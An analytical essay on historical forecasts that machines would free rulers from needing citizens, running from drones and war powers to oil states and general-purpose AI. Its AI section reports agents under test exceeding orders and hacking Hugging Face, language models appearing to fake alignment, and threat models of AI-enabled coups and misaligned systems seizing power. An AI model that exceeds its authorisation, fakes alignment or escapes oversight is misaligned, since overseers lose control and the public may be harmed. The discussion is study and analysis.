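President Obama joined NATO's air war in Libya on 19 March 2011 and did not get Congress's approval. In June, after the War Powers Resolution's deadline for that approval had passed, his administration sent Congress a report arguing that the operation did not amount to hostilities under the law. As PolitiFact quoted it, the report said there was no sustained fighting, no American ground troops, and no "U.S. casualties or a serious threat thereof". It also said escalation was unlikely. According to JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution*, the Pentagon's chief lawyer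 and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, had both told Obama they disagreed.

In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), the State Department's top lawyer agreed that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law. But according to Just Security, a website on national security law, the House committee that drafted the 1973 War Powers Resolution chose the word "hostilities" because it thought the term somewhat broader than "armed conflict". It is therefore hard to see how the Libya operation could have been an armed conflict without also being "hostilities".

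Singer made Libya his main case. From 23 April, American drones carried out at least 146 strikes there and found targets for NATO's piloted jets. In June, Gaddafi's forces shot down an American helicopter, but it was unmanned and the press hardly noticed. That October, Obama notified Congress that he was sending 100 soldiers to train Ugandan forces, under orders to avoid combat. Meanwhile, drones went on bombing Libya without congressional approval. Singer concluded that presidents now needed permission only for operations that put Americans in danger.

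He went too far in calling drones critical to starting the war without Congress. The United States started it with cruise missiles and piloted aircraft, five weeks before the first drone strike. An American F-15 crashed in Libya on the third day, but both airmen survived and the bombing went on. President Clinton had also continued the Kosovo war past the sixty-day limit using piloted aircraft, after the House split 213 to 213 on whether to support him. Congress could have stopped the Libyan war and chose not to. In June 2011 the House voted against authorising the operation, then voted against cutting off money for most of it.

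On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration began killing people on boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America. The first strike killed eleven. Over roughly the next two months there were at least 21 more strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, with at least 83 deaths, according to Just Security. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval was due to run out on 3 November. Shortly before then, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a group of lawmakers that the limit did not apply because the strikes were not hostilities. Lyngaas's *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes* cites two congressional sources for this. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn't apply to cartel strikes* reports a senior official's explanation that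 most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from navy ships, which were too far away for anyone on the boats to attack.

Obama's lawyers had also relied on the limited fighting and the small risk of escalation, but this official's case was essentially that the people on the boats could not shoot back. Brian Finucane, who had advised the State Department on the War Powers Resolution under Obama and during Trump's first term, objected that the same reasoning would cover a president's use of any drone or long-range weapon against defenceless people. He said that both administrations had treated missile strikes in Yemen in 2016 and Syria in 2017 and 2018 as hostilities, though those were also launched from a distance.

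This is close to what Singer and Kant would have predicted, because the safety of Americans was the legal reason for not consulting the people's representatives. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in November 2025 found that 51 per cent of Americans opposed killing suspected traffickers without a court's involvement and 29 per cent supported it, but the strikes continued. In October and November, the Senate narrowly rejected resolutions that would have required its approval for military action against the traffickers and against Venezuela.

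However, a president can bypass Congress without relying on drones to keep Americans out of danger. In January 2026 Trump sent commandos into Caracas to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and at the end of February he went to war with Iran, largely with piloted aircraft. Congress authorised neither. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* noted that the administration had given little public justification for the war on Iran and, at first, no legal one.

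### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

None of these campaigns tests the forecast about manpower, because the targets could do little to harm the attacker. Even so, the campaigns took more people than the word "unmanned" suggests. The US Air Force calculated in the early 2010s that it needed about 170 people to keep a single Predator on patrol around the clock, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who watched its video.

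Both armies in Ukraine use drones in enormous numbers. Ukrainian factories made about two million in 2024, most of them small and cheap. In March 2025 a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee told *The New York Times* that drones caused about 70 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides. President Zelensky said in January 2026 that they accounted for more than 80 per cent of the Russian targets his forces destroyed.

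Ukrainian officials have an interest in these figures because they are asking allies for money to build drones. But Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reached a similar estimate in February 2025, crediting small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets, and that drones worked best when used with artillery.

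Drones have not replaced soldiers in the war between Russia and Ukraine, though both armies do most of their killing with them. By early 2025 Ukraine's army was several times its size before the invasion. Putin said later that year that Russia had more than 700,000 troops in the war zone, and Russian officials reported that over 400,000 people signed military contracts in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had lost about 1.2 million killed, wounded and missing, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000. Drones caused a growing share of these losses and so increased the need for replacements, much as the machine gun had in 1914.

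Drones did change how armies use people. Because drones can spot and kill anyone moving within ten or more miles of the front, both sides in Ukraine spread their infantry thinly, often in dugouts that hold two or three soldiers. Some Ukrainian soldiers stayed in such positions for more than a hundred days because leaving was too dangerous. A thin line is also easier to infiltrate. In the autumn of 2025, small groups of Russian soldiers slipped between Ukrainian positions into the city of Pokrovsk, helped by fog that grounded or blinded many drones. Ukraine did not have enough infantry to keep them out.

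Even a small attack drone usually needs a pilot, a navigator and someone to arm it, supported by drivers and repairers. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, said in 2025 that it made up about 2 per cent of the armed forces and caused about a third of Russian losses. The branch resembles the small, skilled elite that Fuller and Seeckt described, but it depends on the rest of the armed forces to hold the ground from which it flies.

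Robots on wheels and tracks have replaced soldiers mainly in transport. By late 2025, some Ukrainian units near Pokrovsk were moving most of their supplies by robot, and others were using robots to fetch the wounded. Drivers and stretcher-bearers had been dying doing this work. Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months.

Fighting robots are rarer. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only aerial drones and ground robots, and in July 2025 another reported taking prisoners the same way. One unit said that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, going back every two days or so for maintenance and ammunition. These accounts come from the units involved, which had reason to advertise their successes. Ground robots get stuck in mud, lose their radio links and are easy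 targets for drones. Soldiers still operate them from a distance, and no army in this war has held a long stretch of front with them.

Ukraine's government therefore still needs soldiers, and people can refuse to serve. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had built his reputation on supplying drones, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and some two million men were wanted for evading mobilisation. Ukraine has also resisted American pressure to mobilise men from the age of 18, partly because the change would be very unpopular. Men who avoid service have limited what their government can do, whether or not conscripts win rights in exchange for serving.

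### The score

The prediction that drones would weaken the public's restraint on war was partly right. American presidents need fewer citizens to risk their lives against enemies who cannot shoot back, and two administrations have used the absence of risk as a reason not to seek Congress's approval. The public has therefore lost some influence over small campaigns. But the restraint was never very strong, and presidents had already avoided it by using piloted aircraft and borrowing money. Voters can still remove a president, and Congress can still cut off funds. The war in Ukraine provides little evidence either way, because an invaded country has no choice about whether to start a war.

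The prediction that drones would reduce the need for soldiers has not come true in a major war so far. Human-operated drones have taken over much of the killing in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but each country has still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. That need might fall if fully autonomous forces could hold ground without people. Nobody yet knows whether they could, but ground robots are improving quickly.

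## Why the forecasts missed, and how much the record proves

None of the nine forecasts was a full hit, which would require that rulers came to need people less and that people lost power because of it. Two were partial hits. Three others were misses, but each had one part that came partly true.

| Forecast | Source of leverage | Did the technology work as claimed? | Did the need fall? | Did people lose power as a result? | Verdict |
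|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns would secure colonial rule | Obedience, staffing the state | Yes, against massed attacks | No | Yes, for decades, but through conquest | Miss |
| Small tank forces would replace mass armies | Military service | Mostly | No, it rose | No | Miss |
| Bombers would replace large armies | Military service | Partly in Iraq, not against cities | Only in Iraq | No | Miss, with a partial hit in Iraq |
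| The atomic bomb would end popular revolt | Obedience | Not against revolts | No | No | Miss |
| Modern dictatorships could not fall from within | Obedience, staffing the state | Partly | No, it rose | No, though they had little to lose | Miss |
| Automation would leave most people jobless | Labour | Not by the dates given | Only for some groups | Mostly not | Miss, with a partial hit for southern farm workers |
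| Industrial workers would lose their political power | Labour | Mostly | Yes | At work, but much less at elections | Partial hit |
| Citizens would lose power as mass armies ended | Military service | Unclear, since budgets and politics also shrank armies | Yes, until Russia attacked Ukraine | Mostly not | Partial hit |
| Drones would free leaders from soldiers and voters | Military service, consent to war | Yes, at killing | In small wars only | Some say over small wars | Miss on soldiers, partial hit on restraint |

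In most of these cases the technology did much of what its enthusiasts promised, so bad engineering explains few of the misses.

### Six reasons

Most machines took over one thing that people did for a ruler and left the rest. Maxim guns could destroy an army but could not collect taxes in Kano. Drones do most of the killing in Ukraine but don't hold ground. Governments that stopped drafting young men still wanted their work and their taxes. The cotton harvester is an exception, because planters in the American South had wanted little from Black farm workers except field labour, and the machine removed most of the need for it.

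In war, rivals also copied the weapon. Once both sides had tanks or bombers, the side with more people and factories could wear the other down, so numbers mattered again. The same thing is happening with drones. The atomic bomb was an exception, because it led its owners to avoid fighting each other. But copying between employers spreads job losses, because when one steelmaker finds a way to manage with fewer workers, its competitors have to follow or lose business. The failed military forecasts are therefore poor evidence about work.

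Cheap weapons often reached the weaker side. Ethiopians had rifles at Adwa, and guerrillas later had Kalashnikovs. But the tribes in Iraq never acquired aircraft, and Iraq is one of the few places where a new weapon let a government manage with far fewer soldiers.

Machines also created new work for people. Machines used for control and destruction needed a lot of staff. The Stasi needed people to open the letters and write up the results, and the RAF needed officers on the ground and Iraqis who would talk to them. In factories and offices a machine usually needs fewer people than it replaces, which is why companies buy it. The economist Wassily Leontief, in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), wrote that a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand switchboard operators thirty years earlier and took a few dozen by 1979. The new work that kept people employed appeared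 in other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, found that American employment grew by 17.5 per cent between 1980 and 2007, and that occupations with many new job titles accounted for about half of the growth. This is a correlation, and a growing occupation may simply gain more titles, but it fits what happened after the automation scare of the 1960s.

The forecasts missed partly because soldiers and police could refuse to use force, as some did at Peshawar in 1930 and Lisbon in 1974, and officials could decline to order it, as in Leipzig. But Iran's security forces kept shooting in January 2026. The possibility of refusal also has little to do with automation, because an employer who buys a machine doesn't have to order anybody to shoot.

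The last reason is that rights and organisations outlasted the need that had helped to win them. This accounts more for the partial hits, where the need fell but people kept power, than for the misses. Young men kept the vote when the draft ended, and pensioners defended their benefits. Unions held up much less well, as in New Zealand after a change in the law, because they have to keep recruiting. Voters stay on the rolls unless somebody removes them, as happened to Black citizens of Mississippi by the end of the nineteenth century.

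Six reasons are a lot for nine cases, especially when chosen with hindsight. A list that long could explain almost any set of misses. Somewhat better evidence comes from examples where one of the reasons didn't apply and the forecast was more accurate, such as the Iraqi tribes without aircraft and the farm workers whose one contribution a machine could replace, but there are only a handful of these.

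### What the list leaves out

These nine forecasts are the ones people still quote, so they aren't a random sample. A spectacular failure is more fun to quote than a modest success, and people may remember a warning that came true as part of the history of the group it harmed rather than as a forecast.

British handloom weavers made a forecast that is missing from the list and may count as nearly correct. They said that power looms would ruin them, and in 1826 weavers in Lancashire smashed the looms. The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from roughly 240,000 in 1830 to perhaps 43,000 in 1850, and Parliament refused to set them a minimum wage. Working men in general later won the vote, but too late for most of the weavers.

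The record is also biased by who gets to publish. Books warning that rulers may stop needing their people come mostly from countries where rulers still have to tolerate such books, which favors predictions that missed. But people also tend to remember predictions that came true, such as Orwell's about the cold war, which biases the record the other way.

The nine cases also overlap. Tanks, bombers, the end of conscription and drones all concern how many soldiers a war takes, and one world war settled the forecasts about both tanks and bombers. The atomic bomb and the totalitarian model were both supposed to prevent revolt, and the Cold War tested both. The writers on automation and on post-industrial society were largely arguing about the same factory workers. Counting colonial rule, the nine cases amount to about four separate tests.

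Some forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. Bell was early about factory workers, whose share of American jobs has fallen more slowly than he expected but has kept falling, largely for the reasons he gave. Britain's regular army, with about 70,000 trained soldiers, is now nearly as small as Fuller predicted for 1946, but not for the reason he gave. It shrank because the country felt safe and wanted to save money, and it has fewer than 300 tanks, far short of what he expected.

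### What nine misses are worth as a number

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, devised a rule in the eighteenth century for estimating a chance from a short run of results. Suppose that every forecast of this kind has the same unknown chance $p$ of being a hit, and that before looking at any cases we think every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ hits in $n$ forecasts, the chance that the next one is a hit is

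$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no hits, the formula is easy to derive. A run of $n$ misses has probability $(1-p)^n$, so we weight each value of $p$ by that and take the average:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/\big((n+1)(n+2)\big)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The answer depends heavily on how we count.

| Way of counting | Hits | Forecasts | Chance that the next is a hit |
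|---|---|---|---|
| Only full hits count | 0 | 9 | 1/11, or 9% |
| Only four cases are independent | 0 | 4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| The two partial hits count as hits | 2 | 9 | 3/11, or 27% |
| All five cases that came partly true count as hits | 5 | 9 | 6/11, or 55% |

The last line is too generous, because in most of those cases people kept most of their power. But even the 9 per cent depends on the starting assumption. If we begin by treating extreme values of $p$ as more likely than middle ones, as statisticians often do, nine misses give 5 per cent. A run of misses is also not very surprising. If one such forecast in five were a hit, nine independent forecasts would all miss about 13 per cent of the time, and four would all miss about 41 per cent of the time.

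The bigger problem is the assumption that the next forecast will be like the past ones. If it concerns a machine that works in a new way, the old cases may be of little help in judging it. Nearly all the past forecasters also thought their machine was different, which is a good reason for suspicion, but a new forecast still has to be judged on what the machine can do, who else can get it, and which people it still depends on.

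### Working horses

By 1900, predictions that machines would replace the horse had failed repeatedly. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, describes several. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, so some observers in eighteenth-century England expected canals to reduce the need for horses. But cheaper transport led people to move far more goods, and the demand for horses held up.

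In 1831 the owner of a coach service wrote of "annihilation" by the railways. He was right about his own trade, since the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But railways relied on horses to bring goods and passengers to the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold from 1840 to 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in a passage reprinted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015). Horses alone peaked on farms at about 21.4 million in 1915, according to The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013). Then tractors, cars and trucks took over. Csorba's government report, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), put the combined number of horses and mules at almost 26 million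 in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. By 1956, nearly half of the horses and mules leaving farms went to slaughter, mostly for dog and cat food.

Tractors replaced farm horses slowly enough for the change to look reassuring. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker told farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

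Economists often reply that the less productive worker will always have something to do because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the job for which it gives up least. The online essay uses an example to show why this did not save the horse. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse should plough. If a farm has three acres to plough and the horse ploughs one, the tractor has time to haul ten more ton-miles. But if those ten ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer does better without it.

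Leontief thought the same could happen to workers. In a 1982 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that computers were taking over mental work, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide. American unemployment was then above 10 per cent and has mostly been far lower since, so his forecast was also either wrong or early.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think people differ from horses because people are better than machines at new and more complicated tasks. In their model, automation lowers wages, which makes it more profitable to invent new work for people and so restores the balance between automation and new work. The balance does not return if inventing machines that replace people has become permanently easier than inventing work for them. But the contrast with horses is less sharp than they suggest, because the railways also created new work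 for horses, which lasted until an engine could do it too.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital and that customers often want to deal with a human being, though they concede that ownership is very unequal. Leontief himself pointed out the most important difference in 1979, which is that people, unlike horses, can think for themselves and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted the country to choose shorter working hours and support for family incomes. But horses never had political power to lose, so we can't learn from the comparison whether votes still have power once rulers no longer need the voters. Oil states offer some evidence on that.

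### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

A rentier state gets most of its money from resource income such as oil, so it has little need to tax its people's work. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that a government with such income could bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents without depending on its citizens. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation".

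*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested the idea beyond the Middle East, on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a later review of the research, makes the narrower claim that oil helps existing autocracies survive. States with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979, but after 1979 those without it were almost three times as likely to do so.

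Ross's explanation is that most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so money that had gone to foreign companies now went to the rulers. The timing supports the theory, because control of the income seemed to be what mattered. In a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, people monitored officials more when researchers introduced a tax, but not when they introduced a windfall.

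Other researchers doubt that oil generally hinders democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that changes in a country's oil income did not lead to changes in its democracy. Ross and a colleague replied that analyzing the years after 1980 separately changes the result. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner think the oil curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also think the small Gulf states distort the data through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies. On this evidence, oil money probably helped some autocrats after the 1970s, most clearly in the Gulf, but it did not help them everywhere.

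The closest match to the predictions is in Kuwait and Qatar. Before oil, their rulers depended on merchants for customs duties and loans, and the merchants expected a say in return. Jill Crystal argued in a 1990 study that once oil revenue went directly to the rulers, the merchants gave up that say in exchange for wealth. The merchants were a rich minority, so their case doesn't show that ordinary people became politically dispensable.

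Rulers with oil still need their people's obedience. In 2011, when uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but in autumn 1978 striking oil workers cut production by more than half, and he fell within months.

Studies of places that were democratic before they had oil disagree. Some find that oil makes democracies last longer, others find no effect, and a smaller group finds that it protects rich democracies and endangers poor ones. Smith and Waldner cite research on American states going back to the late 1920s, in which more income from oil and coal went with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Voters in those states could still vote a governor out.

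## Whether general-purpose AI removes the reasons the earlier forecasts failed

The ruler of an oil state can manage without taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers, clerks and police. General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of mental work and, with robots, some physical work, might one day replace all three. Several writers forecast that it will, and that ordinary people will then lose political power.

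### The forecast and its dates

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also do the work, so governments have to keep them educated and reasonably willing. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep using people will lose out to those that don't. This can happen without a plan or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

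*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how the change might spread through office work. Companies first stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff, then managers, until a few have no human employees. States that rely on taxes from AI companies then have little reason to pay for schools or welfare. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that a government with no use for educated workers may not fund the schools.

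AI could also make ordinary people politically dispensable more quickly, without any change in the wider economy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a head of state, or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power. A coup now takes the cooperation of many people, and AI might replace them.

Some of these writers give timeframes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, thinks large-scale automation is particularly likely in the next five to ten years. Kulveit and colleagues give no timeframe, and some people who expect automation to undermine democracy think it could take centuries.

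One testable version of the forecast is that by the mid-2030s AI will let at least some governments do without most people's work, taxes, military service and cooperation, and that people there will lose political power as a result. A decline in democracy alone would not prove this right, since von Knebel cites data showing 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI had replaced hardly anyone. In the most extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even the rulers lose control to AI systems.

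### Machines that do more than one thing

Earlier machines mostly replaced one kind of contribution that ordinary people made, and rulers still depended on the others. Nearly all of these contributions involve mental work. Clerks, tax inspectors, engineers and intelligence analysts all do it, and most tax revenue comes from wages or from what wage earners buy. A machine that could do most mental work would make rulers less dependent on people for production, administration and tax revenue at the same time.

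AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, have improved faster than some of the forecasters assumed. METR, a research organisation that tests them, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Drago and Laine cited its estimate that this length was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated about four. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could manage tasks of three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as its tests can measure. But these are self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and at these lengths the models fail half the time, which few employers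 would accept.

Automation of physical work is further behind. Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do any office job, and von Knebel concedes that drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, compared with more than 3.5 billion workers worldwide. Amazon has over a million warehouse robots and still employs about 1.5 million people, though The New York Times reported in October 2025 that its managers hoped robots would let them avoid hiring more than half a million people by 2033.

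The effect on taxes is easier to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for a century. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling is 46 per cent of national income. If workers' share fell to 20 per cent, the ceiling would fall to 18 per cent.

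Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use that governments would collect where customers use the model rather than where a company hosts it. The revenue could keep a government solvent, but it would not restore much of the government's dependence on workers. The surcharge would fall only on final services, so the government would still need customers with money to spend, but many of them might be living on government payments.

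Partial automation could also increase some people's leverage. If AI did nine-tenths of the work in a port or a ministry, the people doing the rest could still shut it down, as American dockers did in 2024 after containers had eliminated most dock jobs. But they would be a small group, and most people would have nothing to withhold.

### Rivals with the same machines

When rivals copied a weapon, the number of people on each side mattered again. If machines could also build and operate the weapons, copying would no longer restore the need for people, because the advantage would go to the side with more chips, power stations and raw materials.

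Competition between states might harm ordinary people. Drago and Laine draw on a model by McInnes and colleagues, in which states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive against their neighbours. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and economic inequality fell. If AI makes a state that neglects its people stronger than one that looks after them, every state will come under pressure to neglect them.

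MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the further possibility that rivals never catch up. Suppose an economy's size at time $t$ is $e^{t^n}$, and a leading country is ahead of the others by a fixed time $c$. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

$$e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}$$

With ordinary exponential growth, $n$ is 1 and the factor stays at $e^c$. If the growth rate keeps rising, the same head start gives the leader a growing advantage. With $n=2$ and $c=1$, the leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at $t=1$ and about 150 times as large at $t=2$.

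If rival states stay closely matched, each government has a reason to use people alongside machines, as Russia and Ukraine both do. That reason would end only when a person costs more to feed, train and equip than they add, as happened with farm horses.

### What reaches the weaker side

Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour despotism applies only partly to AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware, so AI seems to fit the rule. But anyone can copy a finished model once its developer publishes it, so rebels can use capable models too, though a government with its own data centres can run far more copies.

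Companies could also withhold their AI's most dangerous abilities, which would deny them to criminals but also to anyone who might need them against a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI so that power does not become extremely concentrated.

Von Knebel accepts that autonomous weapons could become widely available to groups outside governments within two decades, which would give rulers a reason to keep appeasing the public with votes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that an armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit into one large aircraft hangar, and note that swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to stop.

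Cheap autonomous weapons would probably help small, technically skilled groups more than crowds. A reader commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about robot soldiers and popular power, asks whether the dominant fighter will be a young engineer with a drone or an executive with a multibillion-dollar model. Even if it is the engineer, his ability to frighten a government does not give his neighbours a say in how it governs, and the government may respond by watching all of them more closely.

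### Surveillance without a Stasi

Software can now do much of the work that Stasi employees did. It can transcribe, translate and summarise calls and letters, and identify a face in a crowd.

The best evidence on how AI affects political repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software and found that police bought more of it after unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but it had a weaker effect where police had already bought more of the software, which suggests that the purchases helped suppress protests. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including products for ordinary customers. If that is typical, autocrats can pay for repression and encourage innovation at the same time,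 though critics have often expected autocracy to stifle new ideas.

China's surveillance system does not prevent all protest. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions. Police later traced some of them through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, partly because the virus was spreading anyway. Facial recognition reduces the number of people a government needs to find its opponents, but police still have to arrest them, and it does much less to reduce the number needed to control a large crowd.

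### Whether people will get the new work

After earlier automation, people could move into more complicated jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may outperform people at those too, which may leave no jobs to move into. Drago and Laine reproduce a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse once AI can do nearly everything. In another of the model's scenarios, AI remains unable to do a small share of tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI will ever be able to do the last few tasks, and nobody can observe that yet.

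Labour-market evidence of AI's effects is so far limited to young workers. In a 2025 study that Irwin and colleagues cite, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others found that job prospects had worsened for young Americans starting out in the occupations most exposed to AI, while those of experienced workers had held steady. This matches Drago and Laine's first stage, in which companies stop hiring beginners, but it does not show that the later stages will follow. Software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

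If machines took over research as well, the change could speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI's total mental work grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. They expect a century's worth of new technology within a decade if those trends last until AI can stand in for human researchers, though less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. People would not learn any faster, so new jobs might appear and disappear before many could train for them.

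The most developed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. Invention can be quick, but organisational change has always taken decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and they think a growing share of jobs will consist of supervising AI.

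Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the adoption of AI, but they expect competition to overcome this, because a company that holds back will lose business to rivals that adopt it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025, so a company that wants to change quickly can.

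Slow adoption is a strong reply to forecasts for the 2030s, and a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a gradual change.

### Machines that follow orders

Soldiers and police can refuse to use force, and Arendt thought only robot soldiers would change this. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about dictators. Dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, but an automated army and police force might obey them completely. A regime could even store a copy of a loyal model and use it to replace its AI workforce, so that loyalty never faded.

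No government has such a force. Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, where jamming tends to cut the link to the pilot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this could raise hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This autonomy is narrow, since a person normally still chooses the target.

An incident in July 2026 also made it less certain that AI would obey better than soldiers. OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

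Testing may not reveal such behaviour in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers have relied on people to spot and penalise a model's misbehaviour, and that this stops working once people cannot follow what the model does. They also cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake agreement with their developers' aims.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their orders, whereas the soldiers at Peshawar in 1930 refused theirs. An agent that exceeds its orders does not protect civilians, and might harm them in ways its commander never intended. It is still a serious problem for the commander, because copies of one model share the same faults and could all fail him at once. A mutiny usually starts with a few soldiers and has to spread, because soldiers differ from one another.

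An AI army also gives enemies new ways to attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse list hidden instructions, corrupt insiders and cyberattack, and point out that a successful attacker would gain control of the force, not just deprive its owner of it. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who stages a coup with AI makes it easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take power instead, because they have to trust the AI and cannot easily have people check it.

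Veitch (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that autonomous AI is escaping the control of law and the state, because sanctions have no effect on software and governments are making themselves dependent on systems they cannot easily withdraw. He writes that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable". Veitch is a legal scholar and his case is mainly philosophical, so it does not show that any AI system has escaped a state determined to control it. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of the danger, though OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them.

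Replacing soldiers becomes more plausible if developers make AI reliable enough to trust with an army. The forecast that rulers will do without people depends on that reliability, and a ruler who trusted AI too early could lose power himself.

For now, some of the power to refuse has passed to the companies that make the models. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon moved to exclude the company from defence work. A company's refusal is not the same as the public's, and a government can usually find another supplier, as employers can replace strikers.

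### Holding territory

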